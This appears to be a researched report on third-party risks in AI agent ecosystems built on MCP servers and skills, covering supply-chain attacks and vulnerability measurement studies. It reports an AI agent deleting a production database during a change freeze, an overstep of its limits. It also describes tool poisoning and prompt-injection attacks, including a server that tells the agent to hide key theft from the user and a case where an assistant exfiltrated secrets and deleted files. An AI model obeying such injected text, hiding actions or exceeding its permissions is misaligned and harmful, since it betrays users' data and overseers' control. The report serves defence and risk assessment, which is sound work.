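# Third-party safety risks in AI agent ecosystems built from independently published tools and servers

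## How tools from outside publishers reach an agent

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task by choosing and calling tools over several steps. A tool is a function the agent can call, for example to read a file or send an email. The language model inside an agent only produces text. A separate program, the host application, runs the agent and connects it to tools. When the model writes a request for a tool, the host application makes the call. Host applications include chat apps such as Claude Desktop and coding assistants such as Cursor.

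Some tools ship with the host application, but many more come from outside publishers, which range from large software firms to individual developers. These tools work with the files and accounts of the deployer, the organisation or person that puts an agent to use under its own authority. Yet the deployer often knows little about a publisher beyond its name, and the company that made the agent may not know the tool exists.

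Most agents connect to outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for the messages between a host application and the programs that offer tools. Model Context Protocol's *Architecture overview* uses the term "MCP server" for any program that offers tools in this way, wherever it runs, so a short script on a laptop can be an MCP server.

### Servers and skills

A publisher can also extend an agent with a skill instead of a callable tool. An agent skill is a package of written instructions, often with scripts, that an agent loads to learn a task. Agent Skills, the format's official site, describes a folder with one required file, SKILL.md, which holds a name, a description and the instructions. At startup, the agent loads only each skill's name and description. When a task matches a description, the agent reads the full instructions into its context, the text the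 model works from when it produces its next output. It then follows the instructions, running any bundled scripts as needed.

Suppose a volunteer writes a free calendar server and a company's assistant uses it. The server gives the assistant new functions, such as listing the events in a calendar. If the volunteer had published a skill instead, it might be a page of advice: check both people's calendars, keep lunch free, and ask before moving a meeting that someone else called. The skill would not give the assistant access to a calendar, so the assistant would follow the advice using whatever calendar tool it already had.

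A server is callable code, and a skill is mainly text for the model to read and act on. The two overlap, since a skill can carry scripts and every server comes with descriptions that the model reads. In *Agent Skills*, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) liked how small the skill specification is but also found it "quite heavily under-specified".

### One installation, step by step

The calendar server passes through several hands before an employee of the company gets any use from it.

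1. The volunteer writes the server. It offers two tools, one that lists events and one that creates them. For each tool the volunteer supplies a name, a description in ordinary language and a definition of the inputs it accepts. Nobody else has a say at this point, and the work is light by design: Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026), part of the current specification, has as its first principle that servers "should be extremely easy to build".

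2. The volunteer uploads the code to npm, a package host from which developers download JavaScript software. The volunteer decides what goes up and when a new version follows. The operator of npm stores the files and runs its own security scans.

3. The volunteer lists the server in a registry, a catalogue from which people or programs find and install tools. The official MCP Registry stores no code. According to the registry documentation of the Model Context Protocol project, an entry holds the server's name, a pointer to its package or web address, and instructions for starting it. The registry's operators check that the volunteer controls the account or domain in the server's name, and they leave the scanning of code to package hosts and to other catalogues. Many of those catalogues are subregistries, which copy the official entries and apply their own rules. The documentation tells makers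 of host applications to draw on subregistries and not on the official registry directly, so the operator of a subregistry usually decides what a user gets to see.

4. An administrator at the company finds the calendar server in the catalogue of its chat app and installs it. The app's settings file gains an entry, whose contents Li and Gao (2025), in *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol*, describe: a command that starts the program, or just a web address if the program runs elsewhere, and sometimes a key to an account. Here the company, as deployer, decides to trust the volunteer. The maker of the chat app decides how much the administrator can see while doing so. Across four popular host applications Li and Gao found two styles of display. The simple one shows a server's name, its connection status and an on-off switch, while the complete one lists every tool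 with its description and inputs.

5. The host application connects to the server and requests its list of tools. It merges the answer with the tools of every other connected server and passes the combined list to the model. From now on the volunteer's descriptions sit in the model's context, beside the host application's own instructions and whatever the employee types. The maker of the host application controls how this list comes together, but the volunteer chose the words.

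6. An employee asks the assistant to find half an hour with a colleague next week. The model compares the request with the descriptions, picks the tool that lists events and fills in the dates. The model's developer influenced that choice through training, but no person makes it. The host application then makes the call. By default, the host applications in Li and Gao's study ask the user to confirm each call. An auto-run mode skips the question, either for all tools or for those that the user has selected.

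7. The volunteer's server carries out the call and returns the result, which the host application adds to the context. The model reads it and either answers the employee or calls another tool. The result contains other people's writing too, because the event titles in it come from whoever sent the invitations.

All of this traffic runs through the host application. The specification requires the host to control which connections exist, enforce consent requirements and keep the full conversation history. A server should receive only the information it needs and should not be able to read the whole conversation or see into other servers. The volunteer's server therefore gets the dates but not the surrounding chat, unless the model copies some of that chat into the inputs.

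### Servers on the user's machine and servers elsewhere

The calendar server could be local or remote, and the choice determines what the company can check. A local server is a program on the user's computer. A remote server runs on infrastructure the publisher owns or rents, and the host application reaches it over the web. For *Same Name, Different Server*, Kraishan (2026) collected the entire official registry in August 2026. Of its 72,606 version records, 73.1% named a package to download and 35.9% gave a remote address, so some servers come in both forms.

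With a local server, the company has the files. Its staff can read them before the first run, watch what the program connects to, and pin the installation to one exact version so that it cannot change unnoticed. Source code is often available too. In Kraishan's census, 79.4% of the servers declared a usable repository on the code-hosting site GitHub. Reading the repository is less reliable than reading the package, because the volunteer could upload something to npm that differs from the code on GitHub. The drawback of a local server is its access to the user's files. Li and Gao point out that desktop assistants inherit the privileges of the person who installed them, and a program that the assistant starts on the same machine can normally open the same files.

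With a remote server, the company can inspect the tool list, the descriptions and the results that come back, but not the code that produces them. Even if the volunteer publishes the source, the company has no simple way to confirm that the running copy matches it, and the volunteer can replace that copy at any time without anyone downloading anything. If the server needs a key to the company's calendar account, the volunteer's machine may hold that key. However, the program has no direct path to the files on an employee's laptop.

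In both cases, the registry entry doesn't show what the model will read. Bharti (2026), in *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly*, notes that the official registry caps its description field at 100 characters and that this description is separate from those of the individual tools. Kraishan found no tool definitions in the version records, because the registry's format has no place for them. An administrator who studies the registry before installing the calendar server still has to connect to the server or read its code to see the text that will enter the assistant's context.

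### History and size

MCP began in the summer of 2024, when David Soria Parra pitched the idea to Justin Spahr-Summers. Anthropic released it as open source on 25 November 2024 (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, *Two Years of MCP Builders*, 2026). OpenAI, Google and Microsoft then built it into their products. The March 2025 specification added support for remote servers and authorisation.

Directories of servers already existed when the Model Context Protocol project launched a preview of its official registry in September 2025. The project presented the registry as a common source that existing catalogues could build on, and publishers supply the information in it about themselves. The registry was still in preview in April 2026, when its working group adopted a charter, published by the project, that gave no date for general availability of the registry's interface.

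In December 2025 Anthropic donated the Model Context Protocol (MCP) to the new Agentic AI Foundation, a body under the Linux Foundation. Anthropic made its skill format an open standard in the same month, and public marketplaces for skills grew up around it in 2026. According to the *Agent Skills* page on ClawHub, one of these marketplaces, users can install a skill with a single typed command, and more than 35 agent products support the format. In October 2026 the maintainers of MCP released a beta that lets MCP servers deliver skills.

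Server counts vary with who counts and where. At its launch, the Agentic AI Foundation reported more than 10,000 published servers. The official registry held only some of these, and it grew late but quickly. Bharti recorded 3,510 active servers there on 30 April 2026 and 18,966 on 28 July. Kraishan counted 21,643 in August. On 5 December 2026 an independent tally, AgentMarketIndex's *MCP servers ranked by measured installs*, had 78,140 listings, nearly all of them from the official registry. Some of the increase since August may come from a different counting method.

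Counts from outside the official registry are of the same order of magnitude. Li and Gao collected 67,057 servers from six registries in 2025. *Understanding the Hierarchical Structure and Functional Landscape of the Model Context Protocol* (2026) draws on 17 marketplaces. The largest include MCP World, run by the Chinese company Baidu, with 45,340 entries, and the Canadian MCP Market, with 30,136. *Ads for Agents* (2026) began its census with 155 candidate directories, found by early November 2026, ranging from catalogues run by GitHub and Docker to lists that individuals keep in their spare time. Many servers appear in several places, so adding these figures together would count some servers more than once. *Exposed by Design* (2026) covers servers that anyone can reach over the internet. It cites a May 2026 scan that estimated over 21,000 MCP-related endpoints, but its own search in July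 confirmed only about 640 active servers.

Use has grown even faster than supply. Downloads of the protocol's software kits exceeded 700 million in the 30 days to 23 November 2026, compared with about 90 million in November 2025, according to Soria Parra and Delimarsky. Automated systems make many of these downloads, so counts of tool calls are better evidence of use. Anthropic's Claude handled more than 1.2 billion calls a month through MCP in early 2026, according to *MCPは「AIとツールをつなぐ」で止まらない* (2026), ITmedia's Japanese report on a talk by Soria Parra. For ChatGPT, only a ratio is available. Its users made 98 times as many calls in August 2026 as in January, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Usage Surged as the Protocol Went Stateless* (2026).

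This use is very uneven. AgentMarketIndex could measure installs for 24,806 of its listings, and ten of those account for about 65% of the total. The measure is rough because it counts downloads of the package that a listing names, and two of the top ten are general-purpose packages that people install for other reasons. Kraishan's census also suggests uneven use, since the median server had one star, GitHub's equivalent of a bookmark, and 7,156 servers had none. A server like the volunteer's calendar server is therefore fairly typical in a catalogue but unusual among installed tools. The share of entries with some defect may be a poor guide to the share of users who encounter it.

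### How this differs from ordinary software packages

Programmers have built on strangers' code for decades, and much of the chain above comes from that practice. An MCP server on npm has all the usual risks of an npm package, but two things are new with agents.

An agent's model reads a publisher's text directly, in the same context as the user's request, and may treat any of it as an instruction. In ordinary software, a package's documentation has no effect on the program that uses it, because a developer reads the manual and writes the function calls into the code, where they stay until someone edits them. Publishers of agent tools write with the model in mind, and the protocol's maintainers encourage them to. *Server Instructions*, a 2025 post on the Model Context Protocol blog, recommends that a server give the model a kind of user manual. If the volunteer's description includes the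 sentence "always check for conflicts before creating an event", that is a helpful instruction to the company's assistant. A harmful sentence would reach the model in the same way and in the same format, which makes tool poisoning possible. Li and Gao add that static analysis, the standard way of checking code without running it, does not cover such text.

The other novelty is that the agent may pick the tool itself while it works. The company's administrator approved the calendar server once, for a general purpose. For each request after that, the model decides whether to call the server, which inputs to give it, and in what order to use it with other publishers' tools. If the company has also installed an email server that can send invitations, the model's choice between the two for a given meeting depends partly on how their publishers worded the descriptions. With auto-run switched on,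 the employee may never learn which server the model used.

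## How a third-party tool can cause harm

### Four meanings of "unsafe"

Security reports call agent tools "unsafe" for different reasons. Some tools are designed to do harm, some contain a flaw, some accept calls from anyone on the network, and some are legitimate but powerful. These risks have different remedies, so a figure for "unsafe servers" is of little use unless readers know which risks it includes.

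A malicious tool is one that somebody built or altered to harm its users. In 2025 an impostor published an npm package called postmark-mcp, which posed as a server from the email company Postmark. According to Postmark, the impostor built trust over 15 versions and then added code that secretly copied users' emails to an outside server. Users can't expect the publisher to fix a tool when the publisher is the attacker. Postmark told users to remove the package, search their email logs and consider replacing any passwords or keys sent by email.

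A vulnerable tool has a flaw that someone else could exploit, whatever its publisher intended. For example, MCP Inspector, a program for testing MCP servers, accepted input without verifying it, which could let an attacker run code on a developer's machine. *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), guidance from the US National Security Agency, notes that version 0.14.1 fixed the flaw. It also advises organisations to keep an inventory of their MCP tools and versions, which helps them identify the ones that need updating.

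Other servers have sound code but no login, so anyone who can reach them can use them. The NSA gives the example of a small weather server that a developer puts online without restrictions and someone later adapts to handle sensitive data. The operator of such a server has to add a login or close off the network, and the NSA recommends regular scans to find forgotten servers. This category can overlap with vulnerable tools. HOL's *MCP Tool Poisoning* lists a flaw in the MCP server of nginx-ui, a control panel for web servers, that let callers bypass the login. The flaw was patched in March 2026, and HOL describes it as actively exploited.

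Finally, a tool can be benign, well built and properly secured, and still be dangerous because of what it can do. The NSA describes users giving the GitHub MCP server blanket access to their accounts, which could let its tools read and write to every repository, public or private. A malicious tool in the same agent could then get private code copied into a public repository. The remedy is to grant access to fewer repositories and require a person's approval before any irreversible action. Broad access can also cause harm without an attacker. In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted a production database with more than 1,200 executive records during a freeze on changes.

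The largest published percentages usually count powerful tools. Security Boulevard's *The Half of Agent Security You're Not Governing* (2026) summarises a study of hundreds of popular servers and skills by Noma Security, which sells protection for agents. Noma found high-risk capabilities in 76% of the MCP servers that organisations use, and 60% could change data or the state of a system. The volunteer's calendar server would belong to the 60% because it creates events. Another vendor, Island, reports in *Your AI Can Be Given Secret Instructions in Plain English* that 40.6% of server builds had a tool that appeared able to reach files or credentials, run code or destroy something. Island calls this "a capability assessment, not a vulnerability finding".

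### Tool poisoning

A tool's description is the route of harm most specific to agents. In tool poisoning, an attacker places instructions in that description to steer the agent against its user's interests. Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* (2025) introduced the term and reported two experiments with the coding assistant Cursor.

For the first, the researchers built a server with one tool, which added two numbers. In the tool's description, they also instructed the model to read files that held account keys and pass the contents as an extra input. When the user asked for a sum, the agent followed those instructions. Cursor asked the user to confirm the call, but its dialog did not show the full input, so the user could not see that the keys were leaving the machine.

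In the second experiment, Cursor was also connected to a trusted email server, and the adding tool's description contained false rules about how to use the email tool. The agent then sent the user's messages to the attacker, even when the user had named another recipient. This attack works even if the agent never calls the malicious tool, and the user sees the agent using only the trusted one.

One publisher's tool description can affect how the model uses another publisher's tools, even though MCP separates their servers, because the model reads both descriptions in the same context and applies them to every tool it has. Host applications do not catch the result. Li and Gao tested four popular hosts and found that they called whatever tool the model named without independently checking the tool or its inputs. The hosts could even be led to call a tool that no longer existed except in the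 conversation history.

The instructions in a poisoned description may not look suspicious. Microsoft describes a scenario in which a finance team's agent uses an outside server to check vendors' bank details. Someone changes the server's description, and the agent starts attaching a summary of the last thirty unpaid invoices to its requests. Each step is legitimate on its own, because the analyst had permission to read those invoices and the company had approved the server. The scenario is illustrative. Microsoft says it reflects techniques seen in 2026 but gives no details of any affected organisation.

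The evidence that attackers have tried the method is firmer. *Deadbugz* (Fogel, 2026) examines a server that formats and summarises text. After three ordinary calls, the server starts returning instructions telling the agent to look for keys and hide this from the user, so a short test would find nothing wrong. In August 2026, one GitHub account submitted 23 proposals within 74 minutes to add the server or related files to other people's projects. None of the projects had merged the proposal when Fogel reviewed them, and he reports no victims.

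Invariant Labs recommends that host applications show users the full tool description and check that it has not changed since approval. The first measure relies on users reading long technical texts carefully, and the second helps only if the approved version was harmless.

Skills carry the same risk, since an agent loads their instructions to follow them. They also make an incident harder to reconstruct. Help Net Security's *One in four MCP servers opens AI agent security to code execution*, another account of Noma's study, explains that defenders can see a skill load and a file disappear later, but can only guess whether a particular instruction connects the two.

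### Code, returned data, credentials and packages

A tool's code can do harm without influencing the model. In the Postmark case, an agent could choose the right tool and write the right message, and the program would still send a copy elsewhere. Some packages do harm before an agent calls them. OSV's *MAL-2026-5481* (2026), an entry in a public database of software vulnerabilities, describes an npm package that imitated the name of the official MCP server for Postgres databases. The package ran as soon as it was installed and sent information about the computer to an outside address. A remote server cannot open the user's files as a local one can, but it receives every input the agent sends to it.

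Attackers use both text and code. The security company Ox Security examined npm and Python packages, MCP servers and skills between July and October 2026. Infosecurity Magazine reports that 22% of the MCP servers Ox flagged contained prompt injection or tool poisoning, and 16% ran code during installation or import. Among flagged skills, 26% contained prompt injection or tool poisoning, and none ran code during installation or import. A scanner that inspects only code would miss part of the problem with servers and more of it with skills.

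The data that a tool returns can be harmful even when the tool is not malicious. Prompt injection means slipping instructions into text that a model reads, and tool poisoning is one form of it. The ForcedLeak attack began with text entered in a public web form of the software company Salesforce, which became part of a customer record. When an employee asked Salesforce's agent to process the record, the agent followed the instructions in it, looked up sensitive records and sent them out inside the address of an image. The calendar server has the same weakness, because anyone who can send an employee an invitation can write text that the assistant will read. The volunteer cannot just remove that text, because a calendar without event titles is useless. The NSA advises treating every tool's output as untrusted input to the next step, even if the tool has passed a review.

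How far an attack can reach depends on the credentials involved. To read the company's calendar, the server needs a credential for the account, often a bearer token, which anyone who holds it can use. The NSA points out that the MCP specification does not require such tokens to expire. If the company gives its assistant a shared account with broad rights, an attacker who gains control of the assistant gains all of those rights. Noma therefore recommends credentials that belong to one user, allow only the access the task requires, and expire.

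Leaked credentials can make an honest publisher's server harmful. Li and Gao found configuration examples on the registry mcp.so that exposed server owners' tokens. An attacker could use such a token to insert malicious text into the owner's server, and its users would have no obvious reason to suspect a change.

The last route is through the packages a tool depends on. JavaScript programs commonly include packages written by other people, and the volunteer's calendar server probably does too. Code in these packages runs with the same rights as the rest of the program. *SANDWORM_MODE* (Raj, 2026) analyses an attack that used malicious npm packages with names almost identical to those of popular ones such as supports-color. Mistyping one name would be enough to bring such a package into the calendar server. The packages stole credentials, and they also installed a malicious MCP server on the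 victim's machine and registered it with coding assistants such as Cursor. A user could then be running a server that nobody had chosen from any registry.

### Harm from combinations

Two tools can each pass a careful review and still be dangerous together. Willison warned in April 2025 that MCP makes it easy to mix private data, untrusted instructions and a way to send data out, a combination he later called the "lethal trifecta". According to DZone's summary, any one of the three is fine and any two usually are, but when all three are in one session, whoever wrote the untrusted text can have the private data sent to them.

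Suppose the company's assistant uses the volunteer's calendar server, which runs locally, and an email server from another publisher. The calendar server can list and create events but cannot invite outsiders. A reviewer would notice that it brings in strangers' text and reads private appointments, but would approve it after finding no way for it to send those appointments to an outsider. The email server can only send the text the assistant gives it. A reviewer would approve it too, because it has no access to private data and brings in no text from outside.

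An outsider sends an employee a calendar invitation for Thursday. In its notes, the outsider asks any AI assistant reading them to email the coming month's appointments to a certain address. When the employee asks the assistant what is happening on Thursday, the calendar server returns the day's events, including those notes. If the model treats the notes as an instruction, it requests the month's appointments and passes them to the email tool, which sends them. The calendar and email servers have both worked as their publishers promised, so neither has a bug to fix.

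The attack may fail because the model ignores the notes, or because the employee refuses when the host application, under default settings, asks for approval to send the email. But these safeguards lie outside both servers, so neither review tested them. Only someone who knows the whole installation can see the risk, which is one reason responsibility for it is hard to assign. If the company adds a third server that reads its documents, an attacker could use the same kind of invitation to request contracts instead of appointments.

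Sometimes a single server has all three abilities. For example, an email server that can also read the inbox receives text from strangers, has access to private messages and can send them on. Noma's study, published in May 2026, suggests that this is common. Half of the MCP servers that could communicate externally also took untrusted input and had access to sensitive data. Reviewers checking one server at a time could find the danger in that half, but the other half pose it only when another tool supplies whatever is missing. The published accounts do not include the number of servers that could communicate externally, so the share of all servers with all three abilities cannot be calculated from this finding.

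Noma's researchers discovered a flaw, ContextCrush, in Context7, a server run by Upstash that gives coding assistants up-to-date documentation for software libraries. Context7 had more than 8 million npm downloads, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *ContextCrush Flaw Exposes AI Development Tools to Attacks*. Anyone with a GitHub account could register a library there and attach "Custom Rules", which advise AI assistants on how to use the library. Context7 delivered these rules unchanged.

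The researchers added malicious rules to a library entry on Context7 and had a coding assistant look it up. The assistant searched the developer's machine for files that hold passwords and keys, sent their contents to a repository the attacker controlled, and then deleted local files as a supposed clean-up. Context7 supplied only the untrusted text, and the assistant could already read files, send data out and delete things.

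Within five days of the disclosure on 18 February 2026, Upstash released a fix that cleans the rules before delivery. There is no evidence that anyone used the flaw in a real attack. News coverage called it critical, but NIST's *CVE-2026-75130 Detail* (2026) lists a medium score of 6.4 out of 10, assigned by the security company VulnCheck. The score reflects no damage to Context7 itself and high damage to the systems connected to it. The fix closed one source of untrusted text, but an assistant with the same powers could still take instructions from another.

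Meta's "Agents Rule of Two" recommends that an agent have no more than two of these three abilities: processing untrusted input, accessing sensitive data, and either changing things or communicating externally. Security Boulevard, following Noma, argues that real incidents have caused harm without all three. Its main example is the Amazon Q coding extension, into which a hacker inserted an instruction to wipe the user's files and cloud resources, with no data sent out. But the rule's third ability includes changing things, and an assistant that can delete a developer's files can normally read them too, so arguably all three were present. The Replit deletion is a better example of harm the rule doesn't cover, because it involved no untrusted input. Noma prefers to limit the damage an agent can do, whatever the cause, by giving it fewer capabilities and narrower permissions and requiring human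 approval for serious actions.

### What Pynt's 92% measures

Pynt, which sells security products for MCP and APIs, has tried to estimate how risk grows as an agent gains servers. In a July press release, Pynt (2025) put the "exploitation risk" at 9% for one server and 36% for two. Pynt's *State of MCP Security* gives 52% for three and 92% for ten.

If each server had an independent 9% chance of being dangerous by itself, the chance that at least one of ten was dangerous would be 1 − (1 − 0.09)^10, or about 61%. Pynt's figure for ten servers is higher because of what Pynt counted.

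Yosef, in *Quantifying Risk Exposure Across 281 MCPs*, checked 281 popular server setups for two properties. Of the setups, 13% processed input from an untrusted source, such as email or web pages, and 72% had a sensitive capability, which could be anything from basic file operations to calling cloud services. Pynt labelled the 9% with both properties "high risk". That figure doesn't measure how often attacks occur or succeed.

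When an agent uses several servers, the two properties can come from different ones. For example, a web reader may bring in the untrusted text while a file tool supplies the sensitive capability. The 61% figure excludes such pairs because it counts only servers that have both properties on their own.

Pynt did not disclose its formula, as *MCP Poses Security Risks*, an outside summary of the study, points out. Still, a short calculation reproduces the published numbers. Assume that 13% of servers have only untrusted input, 72% have only a sensitive capability, 9% have both and the remaining 6% have neither. A randomly chosen server then lacks untrusted input with probability 0.78 (0.72 + 0.06) and lacks a sensitive capability with probability 0.19 (0.13 + 0.06). For n servers chosen at random, the chance that both properties occur somewhere in the set is:

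1 − 0.78^n − 0.19^n + 0.06^n

The last term is there because the two subtractions both remove the sets in which no server has either property.

| Number of servers | Pynt's figure | Formula above | Same formula if the 9% is part of the 13% and the 72% | At least one server with both properties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 9% | 9% | 9% |
| 2 | 36% | 36% | 22% | 17% |
| 3 | 52% | 52% | 33% | 25% |
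| 5 | 71% | 71% | 50% | 38% |
| 10 | 92% | 92% | 75% | 61% |

Pynt very likely calculated its figures this way, since they match at all five points. However, the match depends on treating the 13%, the 72% and the 9% as separate groups, and Pynt says that 72% of servers had at least one sensitive capability, which would naturally include those that also took untrusted input. If the groups overlap in this way, the result for ten servers is 75%. Pynt either described its groups loosely or made a mistake with the overlap. In both cases, risk rises faster than the independent calculation suggests, but the 92% may be too high.

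Whichever figure is right, it is the chance that the conditions for an attack are present. For the attack to succeed, an attacker still has to get text in front of the agent, the model has to follow it, and any confirmation step has to fail. Pynt's demonstrations show that such attacks can work, but they do not give a success rate. In one test, a web page supplied by the attacker passed through one server and ended up as a command that another server ran.

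The formula also assumes that people pick servers at random, but they pick them for particular tasks. An office assistant may need email and calendar access from the first day, so it can have both properties with only two servers. A developer could install ten servers that work only on local code and never take in a stranger's text. In Pynt's data, sensitive capabilities are so common that almost any ten servers include one, so the 92% is practically the chance that at least one of the ten takes untrusted input. For the company with the calendar server, the number of servers therefore matters less than which ones let in outsiders' text and what the assistant can do after reading it.

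## How often MCP servers in public catalogues are unsafe

The fullest count so far is Kraishan's, published in September 2026. Kraishan could fetch source code for 14,353 of the 21,643 servers in the official registry, and ran a scanner over it. The scanner raised at least one high-severity alert for 11.1% of those servers. Kraishan then checked a sample of alerts by hand, found many wrong, and estimated the true share at about 7.6%. The scanner detected no overt tool poisoning.

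Other researchers have published figures ranging from well under 1% to almost 97%, mostly because each team counted different things. *Rethinking MCP Security* (Chen, An and colleagues, 2026) ran existing scanners on a very large collection of servers, while *VIPER-MCP* (Sun, Kang and colleagues, 2026) counted only flaws that the team could exploit. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) and *Exposed by Design* both contacted servers over the internet. TrendAI's *Hunt Them All* (Oliveira and Fiser) used AI models to search some 19,000 code repositories for flaws. *Stars Don't Save You*, from the same security company, compares the results with popularity and verification badges.

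| Study | Date | Population | Method | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kraishan | September 2026 | 14,353 servers in the official registry with code on GitHub | Pattern scanner, with a hand-checked sample | 11.1% with a high-severity alert, about 7.6% after correction |
| Chen and colleagues | July 2026 | 64,611 servers | Existing scanners, with a hand-checked sample | 96.89% called risky, but fewer than half of the sampled alerts real |
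| *Exposed by Design* | July 2026 | 414 live remote servers | Active tests over the internet | 91.8% without OAuth, 68 flaws verified by hand |
| Zhou and colleagues | May 2026 | 7,973 live remote servers | Connection test over the internet | 40.55% expose tools without authentication |
| Sun and colleagues | May 2026 | 39,884 GitHub repositories | Code analysis, then an attack through an agent | 106 new flaws confirmed |
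| TrendAI | Directory data from November 2025 to March 2026 | 9,695 servers | AI scan matched with directory data | 23.3% with an issue other than a missing login alone |
| Oliveira and Fiser | Repository data from 2025 | About 19,000 GitHub repositories | AI scan, with a partly hand-checked sample | 4.1% of sampled alerts exploitable |

### How 11.1% becomes 7.6%

Kraishan's scanner checks code against 31 text patterns in eight classes. Pattern matching is fast enough to scan 248,817 files, but it cannot reliably follow what a program does with text. For example, the volunteer's calendar server might start another program on the computer. This is harmless if the command is always the same, but if the server pastes an event title into the command, a stranger who sends an invitation could run their own commands. This flaw is called command injection, and a pattern may match both the harmless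 code and the flawed code.

To find out how often the scanner was wrong, Kraishan took 42 alerts from each of the seven classes that had any and judged them against written rules. The share of alerts that turn out to be real problems is the scanner's precision. Kraishan then removed the expected false alarms from each class:

corrected share = share of servers with an alert × precision

The largest class is unauthenticated network exposure, in which a server's code accepts connections from any network, disables login or lets any website call the server. The scanner flagged 9.57% of servers for it, and 30 of the 42 sampled alerts were real. Multiplying the flagged share by the fraction of real alerts gives a corrected share of 6.8%. For command injection, the scanner flagged 1.06% of servers, but only 7 of the 42 sampled alerts were real, so the corrected share is 0.18%, or about 25 servers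 instead of 152.

| Class | Severity | Servers with an alert | Precision | Corrected share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthenticated network exposure | High | 9.57% | 0.71 | 6.83% |
| Packages not fixed to a version | Low | 2.96% | 0.93 | 2.75% |
| Fetching web addresses without checking them | Medium | 1.33% | 0.71 | 0.95% |
| Command injection | High | 1.06% | 0.17 | 0.18% |
| Overly broad permissions | Medium | 0.88% | 0.24 | 0.21% |
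| Careless handling of passwords and keys | Medium | 0.69% | 0.38 | 0.26% |
| Passing a user's credential to another service | High | 0.68% | 0.79 | 0.54% |

The corrected shares of the three high-severity classes add up to 7.55%, which Kraishan rounds to about 7.6%. Network exposure accounts for nine-tenths of this total. Kraishan attributes the exposure to server templates and frameworks whose easiest settings leave a server open. The danger depends on where the server runs. With these settings, a calendar server on a laptop behind a company firewall may be hard for outsiders to reach, while the same code on a rented machine could be open to everyone.

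Alert rates also vary with how publishers deliver their servers. Before correction, 8.0% of servers on npm had a high-severity alert, compared with about 16% of those on PyPI, the equivalent host for Python software. The share was 44.2% among the 308 servers that still declare an outdated connection method.

The estimate is uncertain because one person judged only 42 alerts per class. For network exposure, the 95% interval runs from 5.4% to 7.9%. The correction also removes false alarms but does not account for problems the scanner missed. Kraishan inspected 120 files with no alerts and found real problems in two, a miss rate of 1.7%. Kraishan treats this rate as a rough limit on the undercount, but it applies to files, and the average scanned repository contributed about 19 files. The share of servers with a missed problem could therefore be well above 1.7%. Two cases are too few to estimate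 that share, so 7.6% is better read as a minimum for the problems Kraishan looked for.

### How reliable the scanners are

Raw alerts can be much more misleading than they are in Kraishan's census. Chen and colleagues used AI agents to rebuild and repair published servers for their collection, and more than 37,288 of the 64,611 could then be tested while running. Existing scanners flagged 96.89% of the servers as risky, but fewer than half of the alerts in a sample the researchers checked by hand were real, and different scanners gave inconsistent results.

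The hand check casts doubt on the 96.89% figure but does not give a better estimate of the share of risky servers. Halving the figure would be wrong because one server can have many alerts. If every server had five alerts, each with an independent 40% chance of being real, 92% of servers would have at least one real problem. If the real alerts all came from a small group of servers, the share could be tiny.

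Sun and colleagues tested two scanners on 260 servers. Half had a known flaw, and two experts had judged the other half free of flaws of that type. MCPSafetyScanner flagged 36% of the flawed servers and 43% of the clean ones. Cisco's scanner flagged 27% of the flawed servers and 25% of the clean ones. Neither scanner could distinguish the two groups. If 5% of all servers were flawed, a server flagged by Cisco's scanner would have about a 5.4% chance of being flawed.

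The test favours the researchers' own tool, which had discovered 67 of the 130 flawed servers, and the other two scanners also look for problems that the test did not cover. But both of those scanners confused powerful tools with vulnerable ones, which matters beyond this test. MCPSafetyScanner often treated ordinary access to files as evidence of an attack. Cisco's scanner relied on tool descriptions, so it labelled powerful tools unsafe and missed flaws in the underlying code.

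Two scans of the same servers can also flag very different percentages as unsafe, depending on how carefully the developers tuned the scanning rules. The developer of northecho, a smaller scanner, cut false positives by 48% by tuning its rules on a first batch of 50 servers before scanning the rest.

### Flaws that somebody could exploit

Sun and colleagues made the strictest count. They searched for command injection, access to files outside the intended folder, and requests to web addresses that an outsider can choose. They counted a flaw only if a prompt to an AI agent triggered it with a visible effect, and they did not count tools meant to run any command as flawed.

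Researchers found 106 previously unknown flaws in 39,884 repositories, so at most 0.27% of the repositories had one of these flaws. The count of 106 is a minimum because it excludes flaws that were already public, other kinds of flaw, and any that the tool failed to trigger. In the comparison test, the tool missed 10 of the 130 flawed servers. If it caught all 67 that it had originally found itself, it missed 10 of the other 63, or about 16%.

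Oliveira and Fiser started with a much looser search, in which an agent built on Google's Gemini model flagged 17,558 possible vulnerabilities. A second pass reduced these to just over 15,000. They drew 2,287 of the remaining vulnerabilities at random. Another agent, built on Anthropic's Claude, kept 438, and a manual review confirmed 93 as exploitable, or 4.1% of the sample. The researchers did not count a missing login as a vulnerability.

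The researchers then applied the 4.1% to 19,000 repositories and estimated that about 770 (4%) are vulnerable. But the 4.1% is a share of alerts, so it should be applied to the 15,000 alerts. That gives about 610 exploitable flaws, which would affect 3.2% of repositories if each flaw were in a different one. The share would be lower if many repositories have several flaws, and the 93 confirmed flaws seem to come from only 68 repositories. It would be higher if the Claude agent wrongly rejected many of the 1,849 alerts that nobody checked by hand.

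TrendAI reports a much higher figure, 23.3%, based on the same AI scan. The scan flagged issues in 5,832 of 9,695 servers. TrendAI excluded 3,573 whose only issue was a missing login, which it did not consider alarming by itself, leaving 2,259. It calls the issues in these servers confirmed, but it describes manually verifying only random samples, and most sampled alerts in the earlier work were false positives. Without a precision for this group, the 23.3% can't be compared with Kraishan's corrected figure.

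Public records of known flaws, by contrast, contain too few. *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) draws on CVE, the main public list of software vulnerabilities. By February 2026, only 24 of 119 candidate records concerned MCP, partly because the abbreviation has other meanings. Most of the 24 were of high or critical severity. Sun and colleagues' project alone has since added 67 entries to the list, which suggests that a server may have no entry simply because nobody has examined it.

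### Servers that answer over the internet

The two studies of live servers measured lack of protection differently. Zhou and colleagues found that 40.55% expose their tools without authentication, while *Exposed by Design* reports that 91.8% lack OAuth. OAuth is a standard that lets users log in and grant a program limited access to their accounts. A server without OAuth can still require a secret key, so the 91.8% includes servers that strangers cannot use.

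The gap is smaller when similar measures are compared. In Zhou and colleagues' data, 30.45% of servers use OAuth, so 69.55% lack it, and 29.00% use a fixed token or key. Only one of the four scans in *Exposed by Design* counted servers that needed no credential at all, and these made up 106 of 464, or 23%.

| | Zhou and colleagues | *Exposed by Design* |
|---|---|---|
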